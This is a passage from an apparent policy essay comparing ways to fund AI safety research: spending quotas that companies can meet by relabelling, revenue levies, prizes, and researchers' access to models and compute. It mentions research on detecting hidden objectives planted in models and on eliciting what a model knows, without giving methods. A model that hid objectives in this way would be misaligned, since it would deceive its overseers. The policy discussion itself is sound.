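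Suppose a developer spends $9 billion a year on research, including $300 million on safety. A quota of one third would require it to spend $3 billion on safety. The company could meet the quota without doing any new work by reclassifying as safety the $1.5 billion it already spends on training models with human feedback, $700 million on computer security, and $500 million on content filters and product testing. Each of these could plausibly be called safety work. Delaney and colleagues, for example, counted work on human feedback as safety research.

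Tax rules offer some evidence that companies do this. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a policy that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research spending. The policy also led to some real research, so a quota can still be useful even though relabelling weakens it.

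A narrower definition of safety would make relabelling harder, but someone would again have to decide what counts. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations of dangerous capabilities among the research that needs funding, along with oversight, honesty and interpretability. A developer could therefore honestly meet their target with documentable work alone. If an auditor had to approve each project, conceptual work with no clear output might be the hardest to get approved.

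The field also has too few people to absorb the money quickly. According to the 2025 staff count, there were around 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers. The $3 billion in the example, which is only one company's quota, would come to $5 million for each of them. Much of it would have to go on computing, higher salaries or researchers new to the subject. Increasing the quota gradually would give universities and companies time to train people. Regulators would also need audited accounts, which outsiders lacked when OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team.

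### Levies and prizes

Under a levy, AI companies would pay for safety research without deciding what counts as safety research. The government would charge large AI developers a small percentage of their revenue and give the money to outside researchers. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, roughly the Alignment Project's budget at launch. The company could try to understate its revenue, but tax authorities have long experience with that.

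A levy takes money instead of researchers' time, so it should displace little work inside a company unless managers cut the safety budget to pay for it. If outside institutes hired theorists away from developers, some of the money would also just move existing work to another employer. Compared with voluntary gifts such as OpenAI's £5.6 million, a levy makes the funder less dependent on the companies whose methods its researchers may criticize. It doesn't make the funder better at choosing research, however, and a panel that wanted quick, tangible results would use the proceeds to fund more work that produces them.

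The funder of a prize describes a goal and pays whoever reaches it, so no one has to choose the right researcher in advance. Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success, such as proving a stated theorem or detecting a hidden objective planted in a model. They don't suit a question like whether good behaviour in training will continue in a much more capable system, because there may be no way to confirm the answer until it is too late to matter.

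A prize can reward progress on a conceptual problem if the funder trusts its judges. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered money for ideas for getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. For each proposed method, the judges looked for a case in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, although no one solved the problem. The center announced the sums in advance and evaluated the proposals subjectively, which worked only because researchers respected the judges.

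Funders could also reward past work that turned out to matter. The 2019 analysis of learned optimization, which later experiments partly tested, might have been a good candidate. But a distant prize is a weak incentive for someone who needs a salary. A 10% chance of $1 million in ten years is worth about $39,000 today to a researcher who discounts the future at 10% a year, and less to one who dislikes risk. In Manso's terms, a prize provides the late reward but doesn't protect against early failure. Combining it with a long grant would do both, at least for research whose value eventually becomes clear.

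### Access to models and computing power

A common objection to funding research outside AI companies is that the companies hold the most relevant systems. An academic who can't train a large model or examine its internals may study a problem that developers have already solved or that their newer methods no longer have.

The Alignment Project tries to reduce this gap. Besides grants, it offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT, or about £83,000 per project if the 60 grantees shared it equally. It can also provide credits for using commercial models, which help researchers run experiments on a model's behaviour but do not in themselves let them inspect its internals or learn how its developer trained it.

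Anyone can download open-weight models, so researchers can study their internals directly. Thinking Machines, which has released such models, offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service for safety research on them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its suggested topics include how alignment fails. The five-day automated experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $18,000, so the largest grant would roughly cover two experiments of that size.

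The EU code gives independent evaluators deeper access so they can assess particular models and the risks they pose, and METR's team has deeper access at Anthropic for the same purpose. A theorist with a general question about future systems would have trouble qualifying, and could not say in advance which documents or experiments would be useful.

Lack of computing power is a weaker objection to funding conceptual research than to funding experiments. A theorist mainly needs time, well-informed critics, and enough knowledge of current methods to avoid working on the wrong problem. The UK AI Security Institute could supply some of that knowledge, since its staff have priority access to leading models and advise its grantees, though confidentiality may limit what they can share. Long visits to AI companies would teach theorists more, but the companies would decide whom to invite, and a visitor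 who hoped to return might hesitate to publish a harsh conclusion.
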